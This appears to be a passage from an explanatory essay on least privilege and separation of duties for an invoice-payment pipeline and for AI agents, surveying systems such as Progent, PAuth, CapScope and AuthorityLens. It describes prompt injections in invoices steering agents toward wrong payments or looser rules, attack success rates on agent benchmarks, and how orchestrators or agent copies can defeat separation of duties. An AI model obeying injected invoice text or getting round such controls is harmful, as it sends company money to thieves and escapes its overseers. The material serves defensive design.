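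The problem gets worse if the company doesn't keep proper logs. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an AI agent was using an expired credential. The administrator said finding the cause "took forever" because audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent". Another respondent described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. This caused errors in the company's reports that took a while to trace.

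Both stories come from 1Password's 2026 survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. 1Password sells credential-management software and is building a product for this problem. The stories are anecdotes from people the article doesn't name, but they illustrate how missing records can turn a simple fault into a long investigation.

Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, argues that whoever authorised an agent's access should be responsible for its actions. This rule is sensible when one person grants an agent one permission for one purpose, but it is harder to apply to the invoice pipeline, where the harm may come from a combination of permissions that nobody authorised as a whole.

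The company can make its logs more useful without creating new identities. The program could label each action with the step, the employee who started the run and the invoice number. These labels would help an engineer looking for a bug, and they would take little work to add.

However, the program writes the labels itself. A thief who has the credential can write "step 4, approved by manager" next to his own payment, and an agent that has lost track of its task can attach the wrong invoice number. The bank writes the identity's name in its log after checking the credential, so the program can't type in a different name. With separate credentials for each step, the bank's log would at least show which credential released the money. A tamper-evident log would reveal any later change to the line about Acme, but the only name in that line would still be "svc-invoices".

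## Narrowing what each step may do

A table already lists the steps of the invoice pipeline and the permissions they need, so the engineer can start by splitting the service identity into six. She can then make the credentials expire, restrict amounts and payees, and remove permissions the program never uses. These methods suit a program with fixed steps. For AI agents, whose steps nobody knows beforehand, researchers have tried to derive the permissions from the task.

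### One identity per step

The engineer creates six identities, one for each step, and gives each only the permissions listed for its step. This removes the 44 excess pairings. Someone who steals the credential for step 1 can read the mailbox but can't pay anyone, and the bank's log now shows which step's credential released a payment.

Microsoft similarly advises giving each AI agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, and using separate roles for gathering information and changing things when a workflow does both. It also warns that teams drift from this as an agent's job grows. That could happen here if somebody asks step 2 to correct misspelled supplier names and gives it "supplier edit".

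Six identities also add little protection if the other systems don't check them. Microsoft recommends that every system recheck the caller's permissions on each call. If the bank accepts whatever the coordinating program sends, anyone who controls that program can still release payments.

An identity can only be as narrow as the permissions the provider offers. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined apps that connect to Google accounts through OAuth. One add-on links Slack to Google Drive and needs to create files or change who can see them, but its permission lets it see, edit, create and delete all of the user's Drive files. After testing 11 randomly selected apps, the paper concluded that Google's permissions weren't fine enough, so apps had to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. Step 1 has the same problem, because "mailbox read" covers every email, not just the invoices. The company can fix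 this easily by having suppliers write to a separate mailbox.

### Credentials that expire

Step 4 releases payments for ten minutes each weekday, starting at 18:00. With a permanent credential, a thief could release payments at any time in the 168-hour week. The engineer can instead have a separate service issue a token at 18:00 that expires at 18:10, which reduces the exposure to 50 minutes a week. A token found in an old log file would no longer work.

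Microsoft recommends giving an agent a stable identity with time-limited permissions, rather than creating a new identity for every task. It warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice if there is no mechanism to end it.

The token can still remain valid after the company has stopped needing it. If the last payment leaves at 18:04, the token works for another six minutes, and a thief who obtained it could use it in that time. The pipeline can prevent this by revoking the token after the last payment. Otherwise, the token stays valid even if the bank checks every call correctly. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from observing least privilege over the whole life of a permission.

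Tokens can also expire too early. A month-end run might take 25 minutes, and the suppliers at the bottom of the list wouldn't get paid. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) notes that long tasks may outlast their tokens and need a safe way to renew them. A token that lasts all day is a tempting fix, because a missing permission causes an error and an unneeded one doesn't.

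Expiry does little against a thief who controls the server where step 4 runs. He can wait until 18:00 and use the new token when it arrives.

### Limits on amount, payee and time

A permission such as "payment create" allows payments of any amount to any payee. The engineer can require that the payee be on the supplier list, that the amount not exceed €10,000, and that the request arrive between 18:00 and 18:10. The bank, or a small program in front of it, checks requests against these conditions and refuses any that don't meet them all.

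This would have stopped the €125,000 payment to the German supplier. It would also stop a genuine invoice for €14,000, which somebody would have to pay by hand. If that happens every week, the treasurer will probably raise the limit. The company also needs a daily limit on total payments, because a faulty program that sends €10,000 every second for ten minutes pays out €6 million without breaking any of the conditions.

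Creating a separate permission for every allowed payment isn't practical. With 300 suppliers and 20 amount ranges, the bank would need 6,000 permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to attach values to a permission instead. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let a permission carry a specific amount and payee. Macaroons are tokens that carry conditions, such as "amount at most $100", and a server accepts one only if every condition holds.

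In both cases, whoever issues the permission must already know the values. If the amount is in an invoice that nobody has opened yet, the company can only set a ceiling, which allows more than the task requires. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a $500 limit doesn't mean that an agent should be able to pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100.

Software for building agents often doesn't check the values an agent passes to a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three control which tools an agent gets, but they don't authorise each call with its actual values before running it. A developer who gives an agent a payment tool therefore has to add limits on its payments herself.

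### Permissions from code and from logs

The engineer can find permissions that the program doesn't need by searching its code for the operations it calls or by logging what it does over several months. Each method misses operations that the other may catch, so it helps to compare the two, as in this example with a log from April to June.

| Permission | Found in the code | Found in the log | Decision |
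|---|---|---|---|
| Payment release | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Ledger reopen | Yes | No | Keep, since it may be for a rare task |
| Bank statement read | No | Yes | Keep, since another company's software may use it |
| Supplier edit | No | No | Remove |

This still fails for a January task that runs through another company's software, because neither method would find it. A log also shows what the program used, which isn't always what it needed. If a thief was changing supplier records in May, the log would include "supplier edit", and the engineer would keep that permission.

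An agent's code is less informative, because it mostly just calls whichever tool the model picks, and its log covers only past tasks. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), least privilege for an agent has to cover which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what values the agent passes, how much data comes back, and what the agent hands to sub-agents. Recent systems therefore tend to narrow permissions while the agent is running.

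### Rules on each tool call

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks every call against a list of rules about the tool's name and the values the agent passes to it. For an invoice from Acme, which is supplier number 1043, the rules might be:

```
allow read_email      when sender == "billing@acme.example"
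allow read_order      when supplier == 1043
allow create_payment  when supplier == 1043 and amount <= 8000
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call takes priority over one that allows it. The agent gets an error message explaining the refusal, so it can try something else and still finish its task.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. After the agent calls a tool, the model can propose new rules based on the result. For instance, if the order has only €6,200 open, the model can lower the limit in the last rule from €8,000 to €6,200.

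Progent applies a rule change automatically if it allows no new calls; otherwise, somebody has to approve it. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks whether $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, where $A(P)$ is the set of all calls that the current rules $P$ allow and $P'$ are the new rules. Lowering the limit to €6,200 goes through automatically. If an injection in the invoice causes the model to propose a rule allowing "supplier edit", the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

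Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another prompt-injection benchmark, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The researchers report that the agent performed its ordinary tasks about as well with Progent as without it.

In these tests, an automatic approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The improvement must therefore have come from the rules the model wrote, not from the solver's check. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. A careful approver could presumably do better, but would have to answer requests. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. At that rate, the company's 1,000 invoices a month, with two updates each, would produce 120 requests.

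*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on complete and correct rules, which people often get wrong when writing them by hand. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's result could lead an update to loosen the rules. The approval step protects against this only if the approver notices. A company can reduce the risk with Progent's generic policies, fixed rules that apply to every task. If one of them forbids "supplier edit", no update can allow it.

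Rules can also be out of date. *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that Progent can permit a call even when the evidence behind it is stale. If the purchasing department cancels Acme's order at ten, a rule from nine still allows the €6,200 payment.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. A false invoice that matches Acme's open order would get through.

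### Permission hierarchies

MiniScope starts from the permissions that providers already offer, so nobody has to write rules by hand. It arranges them by which ones include others. "Manage mailbox" includes "read mailbox", for example, so an agent that only has to read mail should get "read mailbox".

According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, MiniScope built this ordering for ten applications. It gives each permission a weight, then uses an integer program, a method for optimizing yes-or-no choices, to find the set with the lowest total weight that is enough for the agent's plan. It then prompts the user to approve the set.

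A user can understand a permission like "read mailbox" more easily than a page of Progent rules. But if the bank offers only "payment create", the hierarchy contains no narrower permission, and the agent can still pay any amount.

### Permissions from the user's request

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues developed, aims to allow exactly the operations that a request implies. In one of their examples, a user with a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account writes: if my Citi balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from Chase. It works like this:

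1. The user signs the request, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the request into simple code. An ordinary program then extracts the call that the bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to the Citi account for a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that also covers where the number came from.
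4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, does the division itself, and pays.

If the agent requests $301 or names a different payee, Chase asks the user to confirm, regardless of whether an injection, a bug or a mistake caused the difference.

The advantage over an ordinary permission or limit is clear when a clerk writes, "Pay Acme €6,200 to the account on the supplier list."

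| What the agent tries | "Payment create" alone | Known suppliers, up to €10,000 | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,200 to Acme | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| €6,300 to Acme | Pays | Pays | Asks the clerk |
| €6,200 to Becker Labs | Pays | Pays | Asks the clerk |
| €6,200 to an unknown account | Pays | Refuses | Asks the clerk |

PAuth's benchmark has 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that deviate from them by changing an amount or payee, using the wrong tool, or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634, but Sharma and colleagues use "blocked" to mean that the user got a question, so this protection still depends on the user's answer.

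PAuth let the agent finish 71 of the 100 tasks, as originally worded, without asking the user anything. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file. After the researchers filled in the missing details, PAuth let the agent finish all 100. One task had asked the agent to check and update next month's rent payment, and the researchers added that the rent should be 1,200. Sharma and colleagues count the 29 interruptions as correct because the requests didn't specify what to do, but a user who thought his request was clear would probably call them false refusals.

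The perfect scores also depend on favourable conditions. The tasks were mostly unambiguous, and PAuth assumes that the user reviews each request carefully and that the bank's model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would usually cause only an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match a wrong payment by chance. That seems right for random errors, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the separate problem that somebody could manipulate the request itself to include more than the user intended.

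Invoices are a hard case for PAuth because the amount is in a document. The bank can't predict what a model will read there, so it treats the value as unknown, and no payment can match it. If the request is "Pay today's invoices", the clerk would therefore have to answer a question about every invoice. The agent can avoid this by reading the invoice first and rewriting the request with the amount and account number highlighted for the clerk to confirm. But if a thief wrote the invoice, the highlighted account number is the thief's, and the clerk has to notice that.

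The company could instead ask the agent to pay the open amount on order 4471 to the account on the supplier list. If both systems sign their responses, the bank can check the payment without using the invoice. But the bank would then pay the full €8,000 on the order, even if Acme had billed only €6,200.

PAuth also needs the bank's cooperation, since the bank has to run a language model and read its customers' requests. Running the model costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average. For services that haven't adopted PAuth, a company can run a trusted program that makes the checks and then uses an ordinary OAuth permission, but anyone who takes over that program gets its broad OAuth permission.

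### Passing permissions on

When an agent works for a clerk, it often uses her login, so the bank can't distinguish its actions from hers. South recommends delegation instead, in which the agent proves that it is acting on the clerk's behalf but keeps an identity of its own. A delegation token might contain:

```
on behalf of:  a.meyer
agent:         invoice-agent
permissions:   read supplier, create payment up to 10000
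expires:       18:10
```

The agent should have only the permissions that the clerk holds and that the company also allows the agent to use. The clerk may still have payroll access from when she covered for a colleague, but the agent doesn't have to inherit it. The bank's log can record both the clerk's name and the agent's, and if the service that issued the token also signed it, the agent can't replace the clerk's name with the manager's.

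Suppose the agent asks a sub-agent to look up Acme's account number. The agent should pass on a token with only the "read supplier" permission. No sub-agent may have a permission that the agent above it lacked. In symbols, $G_0 \supseteq G_1 \supseteq G_2 \supseteq \dots$, where $G_0$ is the clerk's grant to the agent and $G_1, G_2, \dots$ are the grants further down the chain. South notes that agents that create sub-agents can build complicated chains with no clear mechanism for reducing permissions at each step.

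CapScope, from *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), is an attempt to build such a mechanism for coding agents. Before any file contents or tool results are available, it predicts which permissions a task will need and limits the whole task to those. A prompt injection in a file therefore comes too late to raise the limit. Sub-agents can only get permissions within that limit, but the agent still proposes how much to give each one, and may propose more than the sub-agent needs.

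An agent that serves both the clerk and the manager can hold a token from each, so delegation doesn't stop it from combining their permissions. South writes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group whose members have different permissions. A nightly run that nobody starts may have no user to name, so the agent needs permissions of its own.

### When two sets are equally small

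A task may have several minimal sets of permissions, though most of these methods assume a single smallest one. Let $M(s)$ be the operations that a permission $s$ allows. A set of permissions $F$ allows $A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$, and it is sufficient for a task $T$ if $T \subseteq A(F)$. A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. Two minimal sets can each allow something that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

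For example, step 3 has to read a supplier's bank details. Suppose the accounting system has no permission that covers only this, but offers two roles that include it.

| | Supplier manager | Finance reader |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 12 | 40 |
| Operations that change records | 7 | 0 |
| Can see payroll | No | Yes |

Supplier manager allows fewer operations than Finance reader, but Finance reader doesn't allow any changes. Since step 3 also creates payments, the company should probably choose Finance reader. With Supplier manager, step 3 could change Acme's account number and then create a payment to the new account. For a step that only checks suppliers' addresses and has no payment rights, Supplier manager might be better, because it keeps payroll private. The choice depends on the identity's other rights, which neither role shows.

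*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* grouped related operations into tasks and found every minimal set for each. Such cases made up 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, depending on how a program signs in, and 3.2% of Google tasks. The 33.3% comes from only 24 tasks, but the other two Microsoft figures, 29.8% and 30.7%, come from more than 400 each. The paper generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates don't show how often a working agent has the problem. It attributes Google's lower rate to finer permissions.

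Permissions that allow the same task can differ greatly in how much else they allow. A program that must list and create permission grants on Microsoft Graph can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) or one that reaches 11. Neither permission includes the other, and Microsoft rates both at 4, its highest privilege level.

The paper also reports a test in which six leading models chose from lists that mixed minimal sets with larger ones. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, so they would score almost perfectly on a test that checked only for that. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was better than the chosen one on at least one of the paper's four measures of risk and no worse on the others. The measures were the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services within reach, and access to administrative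 functions.

MiniScope's integer program returns one answer, but the answer depends on the weights it assigns. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. A provider can also remove the problem by adding a narrower permission, such as "read supplier bank details" in the example above.

### Rules that users write

People disagree about which risks matter, so it seems sensible to let them write their own permission rules. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

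One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. The last group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Group | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when asked | Questions per person |
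|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 40.3% | 18.0 |
| Model decided or asked | 53.9% | 46.1% | 10.0 |
| Wrote rules | 39.6% | 66.8% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excessive actions than those who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rule writers and the group with the model was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of questions but did not reliably reduce the total time.

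Participants individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and then usually said yes. For private information, "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

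It isn't clear why they said yes so often. The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", in which case they weren't asked about it. This could explain part of the higher approval rate, but not why the group blocked less overall.

The study has other limits. No real money was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people less careful. Yan also added people to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, because that group was smaller than the others. The original sample also had a gap, of 25.0 points, but only 16 people in it wrote rules.

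A finance department would probably write better rules than these participants, who had four broad categories and couldn't know which actions were coming, but it could still make the same mistake. At a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month, the rule "ask before spending money" would produce 1,000 questions a month. Yan suggests that software could detect when a user keeps approving the same recipient and propose an "allow" rule for that recipient alone.

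### When the task is the whole process

These methods narrow permissions to fit a task, so they can't divide the duties when one agent's task is to handle Acme's invoice from arrival to reconciliation. The engineer can limit the agent to €6,200, one payee and ten minutes, but within those limits it can still read, pay and record without anyone else's approval.

Dividing the steps among six agents doesn't necessarily change this. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread across several agents may combine, and proposes checking for dangerous combinations before the agents run. Microsoft similarly advises companies to analyse permissions together, because several reasonable roles can combine to allow something harmful. If one agent can instruct the other five, it may be able to get the whole payment made with hardly any permissions of its own.

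In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes adding explicit bans on combinations of permissions to the limits for each role and task. A company could ban any identity from holding both "payment release" and "reconciliation sign-off", even when its task calls for both. The agent then couldn't finish the task alone, so the company would have to give the reconciliation to someone else.

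## Dividing a payment between identities

The company could ban any identity from holding both "payment release" and "reconciliation sign-off", or it could let an identity hold both permissions but stop it from using both on the same payment. Either rule can divide the duties in the invoice pipeline, but a company can also satisfy either one on paper while one program still controls the whole payment.

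### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, no identity may hold both roles. If Anna, a clerk, can create payments, she can't release any. Under dynamic separation, Anna may hold both roles but may not perform both steps on the same payment. She could create the payment to Acme and then release one to Becker Logistics that a colleague created.

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, call static and dynamic separation of duty "strong exclusion" and "weak exclusion". They consider the static rule too rigid for real organisations, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles.

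Dynamic separation requires the computer to remember who did what. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching a list of permitted steps to each record, which turns into the record's history as people perform them. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a cheque. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. After two steps, the list amounts to this:

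```
prepare:  Tom
approve:  Dick
issue:    any clerk except Tom
```

If Tom tries to issue this cheque, the computer refuses. He can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

A supervisor can also prepare a voucher while the clerks are at lunch, but then he can't approve it. If no other supervisor is around, a clerk who has come back can take responsibility for the first step so that the supervisor can approve the voucher. This only helps if the clerk actually reads it.

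Sandhu would also stop a supervisor from approving cheques charged to an account that the supervisor opened. Similarly, whoever last changed Acme's bank details shouldn't release a payment to Acme. A rule based only on the payment's history wouldn't prevent this.

"Dynamic separation" refers to several different rules. The simplest one that Simon and Zurko list lets an identity hold both roles but not use them at the same time.

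| Rule | Create one payment, release another | Create and release the same payment |
|---|---|---|
| Static | No | No |
| Dynamic, one role at a time | Yes, after switching roles | Yes, after switching roles |
| Dynamic, per payment | Yes | No |

The one-role-at-a-time rule doesn't divide a payment between identities. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) show that a user can end a session in one role, start another in the second role, and finish the task alone. They regard the rule as a form of least privilege, and the invoice program could satisfy it while still doing everything itself. The American standard for role-based access control, in which users get permissions through job roles, uses the term "dynamic separation of duty" for this rule. A company buying software that offers "dynamic separation of duty" should therefore ask what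 the seller means by it.

For service identities, the static rule is usually the better choice. Programs rarely need to cover for each other as staff do during breaks, and the bank can enforce the rule without keeping a history.

The static rule can still fail when permissions change. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then gets the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, even though he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, if an engineer switches an identity from creating payments to releasing them while Friday's payments are still waiting, it could release payments it created, so she should clear those payments before making the switch.

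### Counting the identities that a payment needs

Li and colleagues also turned static separation into a general rule. A company picks a sensitive task, lists the permissions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that the task needs, and chooses $k$, the smallest number of users who should have to cooperate. No $k-1$ users may then hold all the permissions between them. If $P(u)$ is the set of permissions that user $u$ holds, every choice of $k-1$ users must satisfy

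$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k-1} P(u_i) \not\supseteq \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}.$$

For the invoice pipeline, the list could be payment create, payment release, ledger post and reconciliation sign-off, with $k = 4$. The manual company complies because the clerk, the manager, the bookkeeper and the controller hold one permission each, so any three of them are missing one. If the bookkeeper also gets the sign-off, three people together hold all four permissions and the company breaks the rule. The automated pipeline breaks it even with $k = 2$, because one identity holds all four.

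The company has to choose the list of permissions carefully. It could satisfy a rule that no identity may hold all nine of the pipeline's permissions by moving "order read" to a second identity, but the first identity could still pay and sign off. Li and colleagues use two rules for their purchasing example. The first requires at least three users to cooperate to order goods, record the invoice, check the delivery and authorise the payment. The second requires at least two users to cooperate to order the goods and authorise the payment.

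In that example, Alice has the warehouse and finance roles, and Bob has the accounting and quality roles. The quality role also includes permission to order goods, so the two of them can complete all four steps, even though three people are required.

Proving that a system complies can be hard because it requires ruling out every group of $k-1$ users. With 10,000 users and $k = 4$, there are about 167 billion groups of three. Li and colleagues showed that checking compliance is coNP-complete. Roughly, a violation is quick to confirm once the users involved are known, but no known method can always prove quickly that there isn't one.

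Six service identities form only 20 groups of three, so an engineer could check them all by hand. The case $k = 2$ is easy even for a large company, because it only requires checking each user separately.

Companies usually enforce separation by declaring pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody can hold both. A computer can quickly check that nobody does, but the rule may not achieve the separation the company wants. For example, making the clerk and manager roles exclusive doesn't stop a payments administrator whose role allows both creating and releasing payments. Li and colleagues found that checking whether a set of exclusions enforces the intended separation is also coNP-complete, even in the simplest case. They add that existing solvers often handle such problems well in practice.

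The rule also assumes that holding one permission never amounts to holding another, so it would miss the bank's automatic release of payments under €500.

### Measuring outcomes

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from outcomes rather than permissions. For each outcome, it looks for the minimal sufficient groups, which are sets of identities that can together produce the outcome but can't if any member is removed. With the automatic release, the minimal sufficient group for sending €499 is the step 3 identity alone, and for €5,000 it is the step 3 identity and the manager.

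They then calculate two numbers for the whole system. The first is the share of a fixed list of outcomes that the system can produce. The second is the average size of the smallest group of participants needed for each outcome the system can produce.

Chen and colleagues wrote a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder or reading a file of credentials. They measured 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. To do this, they read the products' source code and ran experiments in simulated environments.

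Codex can realise only two more outcomes in its Full Access mode than in the modes that require approvals, 599 instead of 597. With approvals, Codex can realise 318 outcomes alone, or 53% of the list, and another 279 need a reviewer, who is either the user or a second language model. The average is therefore $(318 \times 1 + 279 \times 2)/597 = 1.467$ participants per outcome. With Full Access, Codex can realise all 599 outcomes alone.

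Automating the invoice pipeline similarly meant that payments no longer needed four people. The company could already pay suppliers, post the payments and sign off the reconciliation, so an auditor who compares what it could do before and after will find almost no change.

| Agent and mode | Outcomes it can realise, of 599 | Average participants required |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approvals | 597 | 1.467 |
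| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

Gemini CLI requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes in Default mode but only seven in Yolo mode. Model review adds a second language model to all but 11 outcomes, so with it on, most outcomes in Default mode need three participants.

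The name of a mode can be misleading about how much an agent can do. OpenCode's main agent can realise the same 537 outcomes alone in Plan mode as in Build mode, because Plan restricts its ordinary file editor but not its access to the command line. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes the command line, which reduces the outcomes from 552 to 76.

These numbers describe what is possible, but they don't measure likelihood or harm. Every outcome counts equally, so a system could average 2.8 participants while letting one identity release payments. The list of outcomes covers general computing work, such as files, networks and software delivery, and a finance department would need to write its own. Chen and colleagues may also have missed routes to some outcomes, which could then need fewer participants than the paper reports. They also count every reviewer as a participant, even if the reviewer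 works carelessly.

### A second holder or a second check

Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects of adding an agent to a system. In replication, the new agent has the same permissions as the old one, so either can act alone. In separation, the old agent can no longer act without the new one.

To tell these apart, they give each participant a score averaged over all 599 outcomes. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can realise alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't help. With approvals, the Codex assistant can realise 318 outcomes alone and 279 with one other participant, so its score is $(318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764$.

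When the Codex assistant starts a copy of itself, the original keeps its score of 0.764 and the copy gets the same score. Adding a model reviewer to Gemini CLI's Yolo mode lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the assistant then needs the reviewer for nearly everything. An agent's job title doesn't show whether adding it will lower the assistant's score. OpenCode's Explore agent, for example, is meant to explore code but can realise all 537 outcomes by itself.

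For example, the company might start four more copies of its invoice agent to get through the month-end rush, each with its own identity and all nine permissions. If each credential has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets one that can pay is $1 - 0.99^5$, or 4.9%. If the company instead has two identities that must both take part in a payment, the thief needs both credentials, and the chance is $0.01^2$, or 0.01%. (The 1% is invented, and two credentials on the same server wouldn't leak independently.)

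Copies can also get around dynamic separation. If copy 1 creates a payment and copy 2 releases it, the bank's log shows two identities, as the rule requires. But both copies run the same model with the same instructions, so an injection that works on one may well work on the other.

A reviewer that checks requests can also be an extra holder of rights. In the Codex mode where a language model reviews requests, that model can bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system for running agents that they built at Amazon. It avoids this problem by not letting anyone who can author an action also authorise it. One model proposes a risky action, and another model, which has no tools of its own, judges it.

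### Four identities and one orchestrator

The company most wants to prevent a wrong payment from being made and signed off as correct. Somebody has to create the payment, release it, post it and sign off the reconciliation. The company could give each duty to a separate service identity, but it would probably also have an orchestrator, a program that starts each step and passes the results on.

| Arrangement | Smallest group that can bring about the outcome | Size |
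|---|---|---|
| Manual company | Clerk, manager, bookkeeper, controller | 4 |
| One service identity | The service identity | 1 |
| Four service identities with independent operators | All four identities | 4 |
| Four service identities, with an orchestrator that holds their credentials | The orchestrator | 1 |

When the orchestrator uses four identities for a payment, the bank and the ledger record four different names, and each identity passes an access review. But whoever controls the orchestrator can still use all four identities. Google's supervisor account has the same weakness.

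Simon and Zurko suggest grouping the identities that belong to one user, because duties must be separated "between users, not just principals", their word for identities. The company should likewise group all the identities that one person or program can control, and then apply the rule from Li and colleagues to the groups. The orchestrator and the four service identities form a single group, which fails the rule even for $k = 2$.

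Narrowing permissions as they pass from one agent to the next limits the damage a sub-agent can do, but it doesn't stop one identity from holding the permissions to both create and release a payment. In L3M, an agent can't give a sub-agent permissions it doesn't hold itself, and Eisenach and colleagues have a machine-checked proof of this for the code that makes the check. An orchestrator that gives "payment create" to one sub-agent and "payment release" to another must therefore hold both. To keep them separate, something other than the orchestrator has to grant one of them.

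*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in separate systems for sales, accounting, purchasing and payroll. No agent had conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases, none involving theft, in which the company had paid more in commission than it earned on the deal. The agents had booked revenue and raised commissions before the full costs were visible, and nobody had reviewed the sequence as a whole.

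The company in this story is unnamed and may be hypothetical, and Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which sells advice on such problems. Still, they sensibly recommend checking for conflicts along the whole chain of a transaction and controlling the orchestrator as strictly as any other system that matters to the accounts.

To get back to a group of four, the company has to take the credentials away from the orchestrator. The orchestrator may notify the release program that a payment is waiting, but the release program should log in to the bank with its own credential, from a server the orchestrator can't control, and compare the payment with the order before releasing it. If it releases every payment the orchestrator requests, the separate login adds another name to the log without adding a check on the payment.

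Few companies will want four independent operators for one pipeline. The most useful single change is probably to move only the reconciliation sign-off to a person with a separate login, which raises the size of the group from one to two.

### Whether a fixed program needs separation

Some engineers will object that a payment program doesn't need separate identities when it runs, because the company has already separated the people behind it. One programmer writes the code, another reviews it and an operator installs it, and the program then follows the same rules every time. Sandhu found this argument in a 1988 auditing textbook by R. Weber. On this view, a single program can prepare, approve and issue a cheque, provided that its programmer doesn't use it in production.

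Sandhu disagreed and wanted three separate programs, with no programmer able to change all three. The separation would then apply to coding, maintaining and installing the programs instead of running them. But a shared component can undo this. If all three programs use the same code to look up suppliers, whoever maintains that code can change what all three do.

Weber's argument works fairly well for the old invoice script. The script always takes the account number from the supplier list, so repeating the check under a second identity would give the same answer and catch no mistakes. The people who wrote and reviewed the rules had already decided which payments would go out.

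But someone who steals the script's credential can connect to the bank from their own computer, without running the script, and send a payment that breaks every rule in the code. Separate credentials on separate servers would still help against this attack. The argument also assumes that different people write, review and operate the program, but in many companies one engineer does all three.

The argument is much weaker for an AI agent. The reviewers have approved its model, instructions and tools, but not the actions it will take on a particular invoice. If the invoice contains a prompt injection, an outsider has in effect added a line to the program after the review, and nobody has certified that line in Clark and Wilson's sense.

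Agents in L3M can also write new programs for themselves while they run. Eisenach and colleagues therefore treat building a program and running it as separate permissions.

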